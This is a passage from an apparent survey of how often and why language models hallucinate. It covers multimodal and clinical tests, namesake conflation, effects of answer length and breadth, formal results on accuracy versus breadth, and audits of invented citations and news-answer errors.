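A model can therefore read a text correctly and still reason about it differently because it came as an image. Changing only the resolution or colour of an image also changed some answers, so part of the inconsistency may have little to do with images as such. Telling models to transcribe the image first helped some and hurt others. *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models* (2026) cites similar findings from several other tests, including one with complex documents.

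Both experiments measured wrong answers to questions with a fixed set of facts, so they don't show how often a model would add unsupported material to a longer text.

### Questions that need text, tables and images

Hildebrand, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *FATHOMS-RAG*, tested whole systems on 93 questions about eight AI research papers. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it read as a statement of fact and lacked any phrase in the reference answer. An incomplete answer could therefore count even if all of it was true. The share of hallucinated answers for four commercial models was as follows, with the number of questions in each group worked out from the published rates:

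| Model | Text (31) | Tables (13) | Images (14) | Mixed formats, one paper (25) | Mixed formats, several papers (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6% | 8% | 21% | 20% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 8% | 14% | 24% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 6% | 8% | 21% | 24% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 23% | 36% | 28% | 60% |

Three of the four models did about as well on tables as on text. Mixing formats within one paper was not clearly worse than using images alone. The high rates came from questions whose answers were spread over several papers. There were only ten of these, so a rate of 50% means five wrong or incomplete answers, and they also required finding and connecting more facts. A program marked the answers, and one outside reviewer mostly agreed with its marks on a sample of 48.

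In the same study, Llama 3.3 70B hallucinated on 64% of the image questions when an open-source system left out tables and images before passing documents to the model. The rate was 14% with a system that extracted text from images and recovered tables. This is weak evidence about the effect of format, because the two systems also selected text differently and another model did worse with the second one. The 64% rate partly reflects a problem covered earlier, in which a model answers even though its context lacks the answer.

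Tests like this can also make mixed sources look easier than they are. *Controlled Evaluation of Graph and Multimodal Augmentation in RAG* (2026) notes that a caption or nearby paragraph may answer a question that was supposed to require an image. In the comparison of search systems in *UNIDOC-BENCH* (2025), searching text alone scored 0.62 overall, searching page images alone scored about 0.53, and searching both scored 0.65. Questions about tables were relatively easy because software could turn them into text. Mixed input can therefore improve answers when one format contains something the other lacks.

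### Clinical records

Patient records combine notes, medication lists, test results and vital signs, so they are a natural place to look for alignment errors. Published error rates are often low. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, Asgari and colleagues examined 12,999 clinician-annotated sentences from generated clinical notes and found that 1.47% were hallucinated and that 44% of those could affect diagnosis or treatment. At that rate, ten 30-sentence notes would contain four or five hallucinated sentences in total.

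The measured hallucination rate depends heavily on how much inference the evaluator allows. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) evaluates notes generated from 100 conversations between doctors and patients. The hallucination rate was 35.2% according to a strict LLM judge, 10.4% according to human annotators, and 9.1% according to a judge that accepted reasonable clinical inferences. The more lenient judge's instructions were meant to match clinical practice, so its agreement with the annotators is not surprising. All the notes came from conversations alone, so even a rate of 35% is possible without mixing formats.

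The most direct comparison between numbers and prose is based on practical judgement, with no error rates given for either. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes a tool in Taiwanese hospitals that sometimes produced an average body temperature that was not in the record. The developers told the model not to add values and required nurses to check every note, but still considered the risk unacceptable. They now display vital signs directly from the record and use the model for narrative reports, where it seemed more reliable.

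In other records, models added small, plausible details. *CliniCIRCA* (2026) found seven hallucinations in events extracted from 52 clinical notes, mostly extra details about medications and lab values. A typical error was adding "twice daily" to a drug with no recorded dose. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians reviewed summaries of 70 simulated primary care records and found 11 errors in the AI versions. One summary attributed a higher dose of a diabetes drug to "worsening control", but the record showed that the patient had tolerated the lower dose and that the repeat blood test had not yet been done. The model had apparently supplied the usual reason for such a change.

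Models also get timing wrong when there is only one source. *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer* found events in the wrong order in two of 31 summaries. Several times the model also wrote that a patient had received a drug that the doctor had only considered or prepared. In *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, which used reports on the removal of blood clots, 45% of the hallucinations gave the wrong side for a vessel and 31% named the wrong reopened vessel. Neither study mixed formats, so better handling of tables alone would not remove these errors.

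Results were more encouraging in the largest comparison with doctors' own work, *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*. Eight clinicians at a Dutch hospital rated 292 pairs of discharge summaries without knowing which were AI-generated, and both kinds had a median score of 5 out of 5 for correctness. However, both reviewers of a summary trusted it in 95.5% of cases when a doctor wrote it but only 85.3% when AI did, and both rejected nine AI summaries outright. The AI summaries were also less complete. Such ratings do not measure a hallucination rate, because a summary with a single dangerous error can still score highly on a five-point scale.

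### People with the same name

Facts can match in format, unit and date but describe different people. Chiang and Lee studied this using 500 names from Wikipedia, each shared by an average of 4.6 people. For each name, a search system supplied five passages covering about two of those people, and models had to write a biography using only those passages. The passage titles sometimes identified the person, for example by adding "swimmer" in brackets, so a careful reader could often have told the people apart.

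One generated biography of "John Hemming" combined an explorer with two other men of that name, who had attended a different school and studied physics at Oxford. Its FActScore was 100%, because that score accepts a fact if any page supports it. Chiang and Lee's alternative, D-FActScore, works in four steps:

1. Split the biography into facts.
2. Group together the facts that a reader with no other knowledge would take to be about one person.
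3. Match each group to the real person whose page supports the most facts in it.
4. Count a fact as supported only if that person's page supports it.

As with FActScore, the score is the share of supported facts. The Hemming biography scores 71%. A biography that clearly presents two people one after the other loses no points, because its facts form two groups.

The Arden buses show how FActScore and D-FActScore differ. Suppose a model writes, "Arden has bought 12 electric buses, approved up to 40 and budgeted 18.4 million for 36." This sentence contains four facts: the purchase of 12, the limit of 40, the plan for 36 and the amount. Each has a source, so the FActScore is 4/4. A reader would assume that all four describe one town, but only three describe the Arden with the budget table, so the D-FActScore is 3/4.

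Even a useless biography still scores at least 50% if every fact in a group belongs to one of two people, because the better match must support at least half of those facts.

In the human checks described earlier, the annotators also counted the people in each biography:

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader would see | People actually described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (March 2023) | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
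| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |

The last two columns are averages per biography and help explain the scores. ChatGPT usually described two people and made clear that there were two. Llama described 1.7 people on average but nearly always presented them as one. It ranked above Tulu on FActScore and below it on D-FActScore, apparently because it copied sentences accurately but did not distinguish between the people they described.

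An automatic version of the score, run on all 500 names, gave similar results. The gap between the two scores was 8.6 percentage points for Llama 2 13B and 8.4 for the 70B version. The much larger model hardly helped, and neither did putting examples with ambiguous names in the prompt. The automatic version probably understates the problem, because on the biographies that people had checked, it gave Llama 2 13B a D-FActScore of 86.4%, eight points higher than the human result.

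One annotator checked most of the biographies alone. Where two checked the same one, they agreed on the number of people at least 90% of the time, but on individual facts only 74% to 85%. The models are also old, and current ones may well separate namesakes better. But each person has a separate page on Wikipedia, whereas on the open web both the model and a checker would first have to work out which pages are about the same person.

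All the passages were prose from one encyclopedia, so these results show that models merge different subjects even when the format is the same.

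## Breadth of the task and length of the answer

A broad request can lead to more hallucinations in three ways. The answer contains more claims, so the total number of errors grows even if the share of wrong claims stays the same. That share can also rise, because the model runs out of facts it can reliably reproduce. And a request for an overview or a comparison often requires judgements that no source states, so the model has to supply them.

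In a controlled experiment, the share of unsupported claims was four percentage points higher in 500-word biographies than in 100-word ones. Most evidence on interpretation comes from a small test of tools that journalists use. When models fill in a large table, they leave out more than they get wrong.

### Long answers from memory

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus. They varied only the requested length, from 100 to 500 words. They gave GPT-4o no documents to draw on, so the study measures factuality. An automatic checker split each answer into facts and searched a Wikipedia page, then Google results, for support. Its judgments matched those of human annotators on 89% of 786 facts.

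In the biographies, the share of supported facts fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For the other subjects, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%. If the number of facts grows in proportion to length, a 500-word biography contains eight to nine times as many errors as a 100-word one. Most of this increase comes from the additional facts, which multiply the number of errors by 5, while the higher error rate multiplies it by 1.7.

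Zhao's team used the biographies to test three explanations for the higher rate. One was error propagation, in which an early mistake leads to later ones, as Min and colleagues had suggested. The team found that an unsupported fact made the next one slightly more likely to be unsupported, with a correlation of about 0.1, but they found no significant link between facts further apart.

The team also falsified the first sentence of each biography, for example by changing a date of birth, and had GPT-4o continue from there. After the false opening, 91.2% of the remaining facts were supported, compared with 90.8% after the original one. This was a fairly mild test, because most facts in the altered sentences were still true and a wrong date of birth has little bearing on someone's career. A mistake about which person the biography describes could lead to more unsupported facts.

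Another possible cause is the growing amount of text the model has already written. In one test, GPT-4o wrote a section of varying length on each person's early life, followed by 200 words on their career. Support for the career section was 92.5% when the early-life section was about 100 words long and 92.3% when it was about 400. A few hundred extra words therefore made almost no difference, though this does not rule out an effect from inputs of tens of thousands of tokens.

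The best-supported explanation is that the model uses up its more reliable facts. Zhao and colleagues compared 400 words on one part of a person's life with 200 words on each of two parts, pooling the answers so that both conditions covered the same topics in the same number of words. The broader request had the lower error rate. For early life and career, 86.0% of GPT-4o's facts were supported when it wrote about one topic at a time, and 88.3% when it covered both. The other two pairs of topics showed similar gains, of up to 2.9 points.

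One of the test subjects was the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru. The 100-word biography listed him as chief justice of a high court from February 2010. The 200-word version wrongly added that he was promoted to that post in 2009.

Part of the measured decline in accuracy may come from the checker, because it counted any fact it could not confirm as an error. Obscure facts are harder to find online as well as harder for a model to recall. The study also tested only one model, which is now old, and inferred from the model's output that its knowledge was running out.

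If the same thing happens with supplied documents, the risk should depend on how much relevant material they contain. Three short documents about Arden's buses might contain enough for a 100-word answer but not a 500-word one. Zhao and colleagues did not test this, but some earlier results fit it. Later points in Belem's summaries were less accurate, and hallucinations were common in RAGTruth's business overviews, which had to meet a minimum length however little information the record contained.

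### Evidence from image description

Models that describe pictures also make more errors late in their answers. In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested whether length alone explains this in large vision-language models (LVLMs), which take images and text as input. They had three LVLMs describe 500 photographs and recorded where in each description the model mentioned an object not in the picture.

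These objects tended to appear late, but the team could make them appear earlier without making the description longer. They did this by cropping the photograph to about a third of its area, or by putting two sentences describing the picture in the prompt and asking for other details. Adding more sentences to the prompt moved the errors earlier still. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a model starts inventing objects sooner when it has fewer real ones left to mention, which resembles how models run out of facts when writing biographies.

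When the team used five different prompts for each picture, about 70% of the hallucinated objects appeared in more than one response. This consistency suggests that the errors depend on the picture, and random drift in a long text would not explain it well.

All of this evidence comes from small, older models describing images. The team measured position as a fraction of the response, so the result shows where errors fall but not whether their number changed. The team did not test a comparable request for text, such as asking "What else do the documents say?" after a complete summary.

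### Interpretation in a newsroom task

*Not Wrong, But Untrue* (Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos, 2025) tested three tools using a collection of 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and five academic papers about the legal fight over banning TikTok in the United States. The researchers wrote five queries, ranging from very broad to very specific, and ran each with 10, 100 and 300 documents. One researcher then checked every sentence of the 40 responses for plausible but unsupported statements.

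Twelve responses, or 30%, contained at least one hallucination:

| Tool | How it used the documents | Responses with a hallucination | Average number in those responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5) | Retrieved passages | 4 of 10 (40%) | 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Read all documents in its context window | 6 of 15 (40%) | 4 |
| NotebookLM | Retrieved passages and cited them | 2 of 15 (13%) | 3 |

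ChatGPT has fewer responses because it accepted at most 100 documents. The paper's text swaps the counts for ChatGPT and Gemini, but both rates are 40% either way. The averages imply 36 hallucinations in total, all in 12 responses, so errors were far from independent. NotebookLM's lower rate could be due to chance, since it is based on 15 responses. The tools differ in both their models and how they handle documents, so the comparison cannot show which of these matters.

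The broadest query asked for the main arguments for a ban. The one labelled "specific" asked for the similarities or differences between a named Supreme Court ruling and a named Washington Post article. Hagar and colleagues do not give separate rates for each query or collection size, but they report that ChatGPT and Gemini hallucinated on the "specific" query at every size. That query therefore accounts for 5 of the two tools' 10 faulty responses. On the other four queries combined, the tools hallucinated in 5 of 20 responses.

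A narrower request was therefore not safer in this test. The "specific" query involved only two documents, but it required a comparison that neither contains. The amount of interpretation a request requires may matter more than the number of sources or topics it covers. Five queries are too few to settle this, and they also differed in ways other than breadth.

Most of the errors were interpretations that the documents did not support. Models added confident claims about a document's purpose or readers, such as that an article was "written for a general audience". They also presented opinions as facts by leaving out the speaker, as with a senator's view of TikTok's dangers. In the Arden case, if the minutes say that one councillor believes electric buses will save money, the model might write "The buses will save money." A reader could easily miss this error because the topic and wording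 match the source.

Hagar and colleagues rated half of the hallucinations as moderate and 14% as alarming. In one alarming case, ChatGPT presented a possible ban as retaliation for Chinese policy, which the cited document did not mention. The researchers conclude that models invent interpretations rather than facts. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because several hallucinations contained made-up quotations. Checking names and numbers would still have missed most of the problems.

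### Collecting facts for large tables

Some broad tasks require many facts but little interpretation. *WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents 200 such tasks, half in English and half in Chinese. One is to list the date, tour name, country, city and venue of every Taylor Swift concert over more than 15 years, which produces a table with 533 entries. The average complete answer contains about 940 data points for the English tasks and 2,000 for the Chinese ones.

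The strictest score is the share of tables that are entirely correct. In 2025 the best system, a team of agents using OpenAI's o3, averaged 5.1%. A 2026 version of *WideSearch* gives the best result as 7%. People working alone, with any tools and as much time as they wanted, completed 20% of a sample of 20 tasks. One wrong cell among thousands fails the whole table, so a low success rate does not imply a high hallucination rate.

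Scoring each cell separately is more informative. Precision, the share of the model's cells that are correct, falls when the model adds false entries. Recall, the share of the reference table's cells that the model gets right, falls when the model leaves something out. A wrong value in an otherwise correct row lowers both.

An example from OpenRouter's *WideSearch* leaderboard shows the difference. The task was to list the abortion clinics operating near an address in Fresno, California, in 2024, with five details for each. The reference table has six clinics and 30 cells. After one search, the model listed three clinics and got 14 of its 15 cells right. In the wrong cell, it gave a clinic that was closed on Saturdays the same Saturday hours as the clinic in the row above. Precision was 93%, recall 47% and F1 62%. The F1 score alone does not show that the main problem was the missing clinics.

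Recall was also lower than precision for all seven models that Wong and colleagues tested as single agents. Claude Sonnet 4 had 67% precision and 55% recall, while DeepSeek-R1 had 57% precision and 37% recall. Fewer entries were false than these precision figures imply, because a response without a valid table scored zero on both measures.

The Chinese tasks had about twice as many data points as the English tasks, and all seven models did worse on them. Recall was 9 to 17 points lower and precision 4 to 11 points lower. Larger tables may therefore increase omissions more than false entries, but the language and the available web pages also differed.

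Newer systems have improved on both measures. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *SearchOS-V1*, ran several systems with the same main model, GLM-5. Their own system, SearchOS, keeps a shared record of which cells are still empty and sends agents to fill them. The last two columns below convert the published precision and recall into approximate counts for a reference table with 1,000 cells:

| System using GLM-5 | Precision | Recall | False cells | Cells missing or wrong |
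|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent (ReAct) | 82.9% | 70.2% | 145 | 298 |
| Several agents (A-MapReduce) | 83.1% | 74.2% | 151 | 258 |
| SearchOS | 83.9% | 79.7% | 153 | 203 |

SearchOS left about 95 fewer cells missing or wrong than the single agent did and added only about eight false ones. Better coverage did not require a higher error rate here, but organising the search more thoroughly hardly reduced the number of false cells. The scores come from the best of three runs, so typical results would be lower.

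OpenRouter's leaderboard, which lets developers compare search services, has more recent scores. As of November 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest F1 for individual cells, 84.0% in an August run, and 21% of its tables were completely correct. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 83.4% and 22%, and Claude Opus 5 scored 68.2% and 20%. These models could read search extracts but not open full pages. The leaderboard does not report precision and recall, so its scores do not show how much of the remaining error comes from false entries.

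Raising the limit from one round of searches to 25 increased GPT-5.6 Sol's F1 from 79.8% to 84.0% and its share of complete tables from 13% to 21%. People had similar results, 82.4% and 20%, but on a much smaller sample of tasks.

False entries include several kinds of error. Wong and colleagues describe a test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro fabricated a national park's entrance fee for June 2025, writing "$15" after finding no information on it. In another test, it conflated two universities, listing a minimum grade for civil engineering from the University of Houston's website as Harvard's requirement. An outdated value would also count as a false cell even if a web page supported it, so one minus precision does not measure hallucination alone. Omissions often resulted from poor planning. For example, when asked for university rankings, application deadlines and fees, the model searched only for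 the rankings.

### What formal results say about breadth

Theoretical computer scientists have studied whether a generator can be both accurate and broad. In their model, a "language" is an infinite set of strings that stands for everything it would be correct to say. The generator is given a collection of possible languages, with no indication of which is the true one, K. It receives examples from K one at a time and has to produce new strings from K, and any string outside K counts as an error.

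Kleinberg and Mullainathan introduced this model in 2024 and proved that a generator can eventually stop making errors for any countable collection, meaning one whose languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. However, their method narrows its output over time and may end up producing only a tiny part of K.

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, asked whether a generator could avoid errors and still cover everything. Let S be the examples it has seen, K \ S the strings in K that it has not seen, and supp(G) the set of strings it can produce. As the number of examples grows:

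- Consistency means that the probability of supp(G) ⊆ K \ S approaches 1, so the generator produces only correct new strings.
- Breadth means that the probability of supp(G) ⊇ K \ S approaches 1, so it can produce every correct new string.

"On the Limits of Language Generation: Trade-Offs Between Hallucination and Mode Collapse" proves that for most collections of languages, no generator in a large class can both avoid invalid output and cover the full range of valid output. The class includes models that predict one token at a time.

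Suppose, for example, that either every whole number is valid or all but one are. Someone reveals valid numbers to a generator but holds back 7. Because 7 could be the exception, the generator must eventually stop producing it. Once it does, the person reveals 7 and holds back 8, then does the same with 9, and so on. Every number turns out to be valid, yet the generator has repeatedly excluded a valid one. A generator that never excluded a number would avoid this problem but would be wrong whenever there was an exception.

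A single negative example, such as "7 is not valid", would solve the puzzle. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that a generator given negative as well as positive examples can have both consistency and breadth for any countable collection. They suggest that feedback after pretraining could serve as negative examples for language models.

The conflict also depends on a very strict definition of breadth. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) discusses weaker ones, including a measure of density that lets a generator miss infinitely many strings. Density is the share of the first n strings of K, in a fixed order, that the generator ever produces, as n grows. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2026) restates an earlier result that one generator can eventually stop making errors and still guarantee a density of 1/2 for every language in a countable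 collection. It cannot guarantee more, because the other half of the strings can appear as examples before the generator produces them.

A generator can have a good overall density and still leave gaps, such as a topic it never covers. When Kleinberg and Wei require coverage in every sufficiently large region of K, the best possible guarantee can be anything from 0 to 1/2, depending on the collection. If strings vary along two or more dimensions, the best generator for one possible K may have to do worse on another.

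Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, allow errors to continue forever and ask how frequent they must be. If Wₜ is the set of steps up to time t at which the output was wrong, a generator has a hallucination rate of at most β when:

lim sup |Wₜ| / t ≤ β, as t → ∞

A rate of 0 still allows infinitely many errors if they become rare enough. One of their proofs uses a branching tree whose nodes hold 1, 2, 3 and more strings at successive levels. K consists of all the strings along one path. Once the examples include one string from a node, the generator can safely produce the others, and it has to guess only when the examples have included every string in that node. Completing 100 nodes takes at least 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 examples, so after 5,050 steps at most 100 outputs, or 2%, are wrong. After 500,500 steps, the limit is 1,000 errors, or 0.2%.

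They also prove that for every β above 0 and up to 1, some collection has β as its lowest achievable hallucination rate. A further theorem, which also covers breadth, shows that for any such β and any density α from 0 to 1/2, there is a collection for which a generator can achieve both values but cannot improve on either, even if it accepts more errors in exchange for coverage. These collections are all uncountable, because the earlier results guarantee that for countable ones a generator can eventually stop making errors and can reach a density of 1/2.

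None of these theorems predicts a hallucination rate for a deployed model. Panigrahi and colleagues show that a collection exists for each rate, so finding the rate that applies would require knowing which collection represents the facts of the world. The definitions assume unlimited time and computing power, with examples in the least helpful order. The generator also receives no question or documents, so it may output any correct string.

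The theorems also use "breadth" differently, to mean the share of all correct outputs that a generator can ever produce. A user who asks for every concert on a tour needs a finite list, and the model can search for the missing dates or leave a cell blank.

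## Whether cited sources exist and support what is said

Recent audits found that many citations in language models' answers lead to sources that do not exist or do not support the statement. Between 3% and 13% of the web addresses in answers from ten commercial systems had apparently never existed. When Google's AI Overviews answered health questions in September 2026, the cited pages supported an estimated 57% of the statements they were cited for. A statement with a faulty citation can still be true, and in the same health audit, answers with better-supported statements were no more accurate than the rest.

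### Existence, support and truth

An evaluator can check whether a cited source exists, whether it supports the sentence that cites it, and whether that sentence is true. In the hypothetical answer below, a model writes four sentences about Arden's buses with five citations. As in an earlier example, a clerk has mistyped 14.8 million as 18.4 million in the budget table.

| Sentence | Source cited | Does it exist? | Does it support the sentence? | Is the sentence true? |
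|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "The council approved up to 40 electric buses." | Council minutes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| | Budget table | Yes | No | |
| 2. "Arden has set aside 18.4 million for 36 buses." | Budget table | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3. "Arden has bought 12 electric buses." | News story about the other Arden | Yes | No | No |
| 4. "The first buses will arrive in March." | Council web page with an invented address | No | No | Yes |

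Two scores summarise how well citations support a text:

- citation recall = statements that their citations support / all statements
- citation precision = citations that support their statement / all citations

The citations support two of the four sentences (1 and 2), so recall is 50%. Two of the five citations support their sentence, so precision is 40%. Two of the four sentences are true, but only sentence 1 is both true and supported.

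If the model deleted the invented link from sentence 4, precision would rise to 2/4 and recall would stay the same. A system can therefore raise its precision by citing less, so an evaluator needs both scores. The evaluator also needs a rule for partial support when a sentence combines facts from two documents, because neither document alone supports the whole sentence.

### Dead links and invented links

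Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested only whether cited web pages exist. They checked about 23,000 links from answers that ten systems had given to 100 research questions in English and Chinese. A program requested each address and counted it as dead if the site did not respond or returned any error except the one that usually means a site is blocking automated visitors.

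The program then looked up each dead address in the Wayback Machine, an archive of past versions of web pages. An archived copy meant the page had existed and later disappeared. The team counted addresses with no archived copy as invented.

| System | Links | Dead | Dead and never archived (invented) | Dead but archived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
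| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini with search | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% | 0% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0% |
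| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |

Rao and colleagues report that deep research agents invented 10.7% of their links, while the other systems invented 4.8%. But nearly three quarters of the agents' links came from Google's agent, and OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than most of the ordinary search systems. The difference therefore reflects Google's agent more than agents in general. Google's agent gave about 113 links per answer, of which about 15 were invented, compared with one or two invented links per answer from OpenAI's. Newer models have since replaced all of these systems.

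The team calls its rates lower bounds, but gaps in the archive can inflate them, because a real page that the archive never saved counts as invented. A mistyped address for a real page probably does too. Gaps are unlikely to explain the results for the four GPT models in the lower half of the table, because none of their combined 100-plus dead links had an archived copy.

Dead links can also distort measurements of support. Suppose 10% of a system's links are dead and 90% of the working ones support their sentences. An evaluator who skips the dead links would report a precision of 90%, but the precision over all links is 81%.

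In a second test, on 2,177 questions from experts in 32 fields, 4.2% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's links were dead, compared with 8.5% of GPT-5.1's and 9.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Claude's rate ranged from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in medicine. The team took the links from the lists of pages that the search tools returned, not from the text of the answers, so the rates reflect how out of date the search results were. Readers may never have seen many of these links.

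Rao's team then gave the same three models a link-checking tool to use while answering 435 of the questions. The paper reports that the share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude. But the detailed results class another 1.8% of GPT-5.1's links as probably invented, which brings its total to 2.4%.

The tool also could not classify 10% to 20% of the links, often because sites blocked it. The team opened a sample of unclassified links from the earlier test in a real browser and found that 11% were dead. If a similar share of the unclassified links were dead after correction, the remaining rate would be about 2% for Claude and Gemini and between 4% and 5% for GPT-5.1, which would still be a large improvement for GPT-5.1.

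The smaller GPT-5 nano benefited less. It called the tool but kept proposing links the tool had already flagged, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers did not work. A working link shows only that the page exists. A model could pass this test by replacing an invented address with a real but unrelated page.

### References that models write from memory

Models without search invent references much more often. Reviewing earlier work, Rao and colleagues describe SourceCheckup, Wu and colleagues' 2025 system for checking citations in medical answers. In that test, only 40% to 70% of the web addresses from models without web access were valid. Models with retrieval did not invent addresses, but those in the 2026 study did. The difference might come from the questions, the models or how each team checked the links.

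The same review gives figures for academic and legal references. In 2023, Walters and Wilder found that GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of the references it gave and GPT-4 had invented 18%. Many of the real references had mistakes, such as a wrong volume or page number. In 2024, Dahl and colleagues reported hallucination rates from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2 on questions about US federal court cases. The rates were lowest for the Supreme Court and highest for district courts, whose cases are written about less.

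All of these models are obsolete. The legal rates also come from general-purpose models and count false answers about cases as well as invented cases, so they do not apply to commercial legal research tools, which search a database of real decisions. Such a tool could still cite a real case for something the court never held.

Experiments of this type also do not establish how often models add references without being asked. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) points out that earlier studies all asked models for citations and then counted the invented ones. When a prompt demands ten references on an obscure subject, a model without search can do little but guess.

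### Invented references in 2.5 million papers

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, measured how many invented references end up in scientific papers. They collected 111 million references from 2.5 million papers dated from 2020 to 2025. The papers came from three preprint collections (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and from PubMed Central, an archive of journal articles in medicine and biology. The team looked for each title in three steps:

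1. A program searched two large databases of academic work, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and matched 95.1% of the references.
2. GPT-4o mini removed items that were not academic works and cleaned up badly extracted titles. This left 1.54% without a match.
3. The team searched for the rest on Google Scholar.

A reference that fails all three steps may still be real, because databases are incomplete and software misreads titles. The team therefore did not label any single reference as hallucinated. It used the share of unmatched references before language models became common as a baseline and estimated how far the later share rose above it. For example, if 1.0% of references had no match in 2022 and 1.4% had none in 2025, the estimated hallucination rate would be 0.4% of all references. The actual estimates for August 2025 were:

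| Collection | Hallucinated share of references | Hallucinated references that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computer science) | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities) | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (journal articles) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The monthly figures add up to 12,738. The widely quoted estimate of 146,932 hallucinated citations for all of 2025 assumes that the trends up to August continued. Nearly two thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where the team examined a 10% sample of papers and apparently scaled up the result.

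The estimate probably misses some invented references. It counts only titles that do not exist, so a real title with invented authors passes. The team also accepted a title if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited it, so an invented reference can pass once enough authors have copied it. But anything else that made references harder to match after 2022, such as delays in indexing new work, would inflate the estimate. Besides the timing, differences between arXiv subfields support the link with language models. Subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing also had higher rates, with a correlation of 0.44.

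These percentages are shares of all references in the papers, so they are not hallucination rates for a model. Nobody knows how many of the references a model suggested. If models had suggested 10% of the references on arXiv, an overall rate of 0.39% would mean that 3.9% of the suggested ones were invented. If they had suggested 2%, it would be 19.5%. The audit also misses the invented references that authors delete before posting a paper.

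The audit's rates are far below those from experiments, which Zhao and colleagues put at 19.9% to 91.4% of generated references. The rates differ because the experiments measure what a model writes on request, while the audit covers only what remains in the literature after people have used and edited that output.

The invented references were spread thinly over many papers. On arXiv, the share of papers in which some references, but no more than 10%, had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points over the period. The share in which at least half had no match rose by 0.1 points. A reader who finds that most of a paper's references exist therefore cannot assume that the rest do.

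### News answers from four assistants

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran the study *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) with the BBC. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 questions about the news, using 14 languages. Journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They called a problem significant if it could materially affect the answer, for example by misleading the reader about a fact.

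The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers. That figure combines several kinds of fault, so it is not a hallucination rate:

| Significant problem with | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Sourcing | 31% |
| Accuracy, including quotations | 20% |
| Missing context | 14% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 6% |

Sourcing problems include missing links, claims that nobody could trace, and sources that did not support the text. They affected 72% of Gemini's answers, 24% of ChatGPT's, and 15% each of Copilot's and Perplexity's. Gemini's answers were still about as accurate as the others', since between 18% and 22% of each assistant's answers had significant accuracy problems.

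Gemini made sourcing claims that were wrong or impossible to verify in 54% of its answers, while no other assistant did so in more than 4%. Gemini typically credited a broadcaster while linking to another organisation or to nothing. When the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked about the Los Angeles fires, Gemini attributed its main points to CBC News but listed five sources, none of them from CBC. The prompt may explain part of Gemini's result, because it asked the assistant to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible. Users who name no broadcaster might see fewer of these errors.

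Many of the accuracy problems involved outdated facts. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each told at least one broadcaster that Francis was pope, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer. ChatGPT also wrote, correctly, that Francis was elected in March 2013, but it cited the Wikipedia article about Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, which does not contain the claim. Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotations, 12% had significant errors in the quotations, including words that nobody appears to have said.

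The BBC's own results can be compared roughly with those of a smaller study it ran in December 2024. Significant problems of any kind fell from 51% of 362 answers to 37% of 237, and accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%. However, the questions had changed, and the first round had used paid versions of three of the assistants. There appears to have been no later round. The rates describe mid-2025, as ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on 2.5 Flash, both long superseded.

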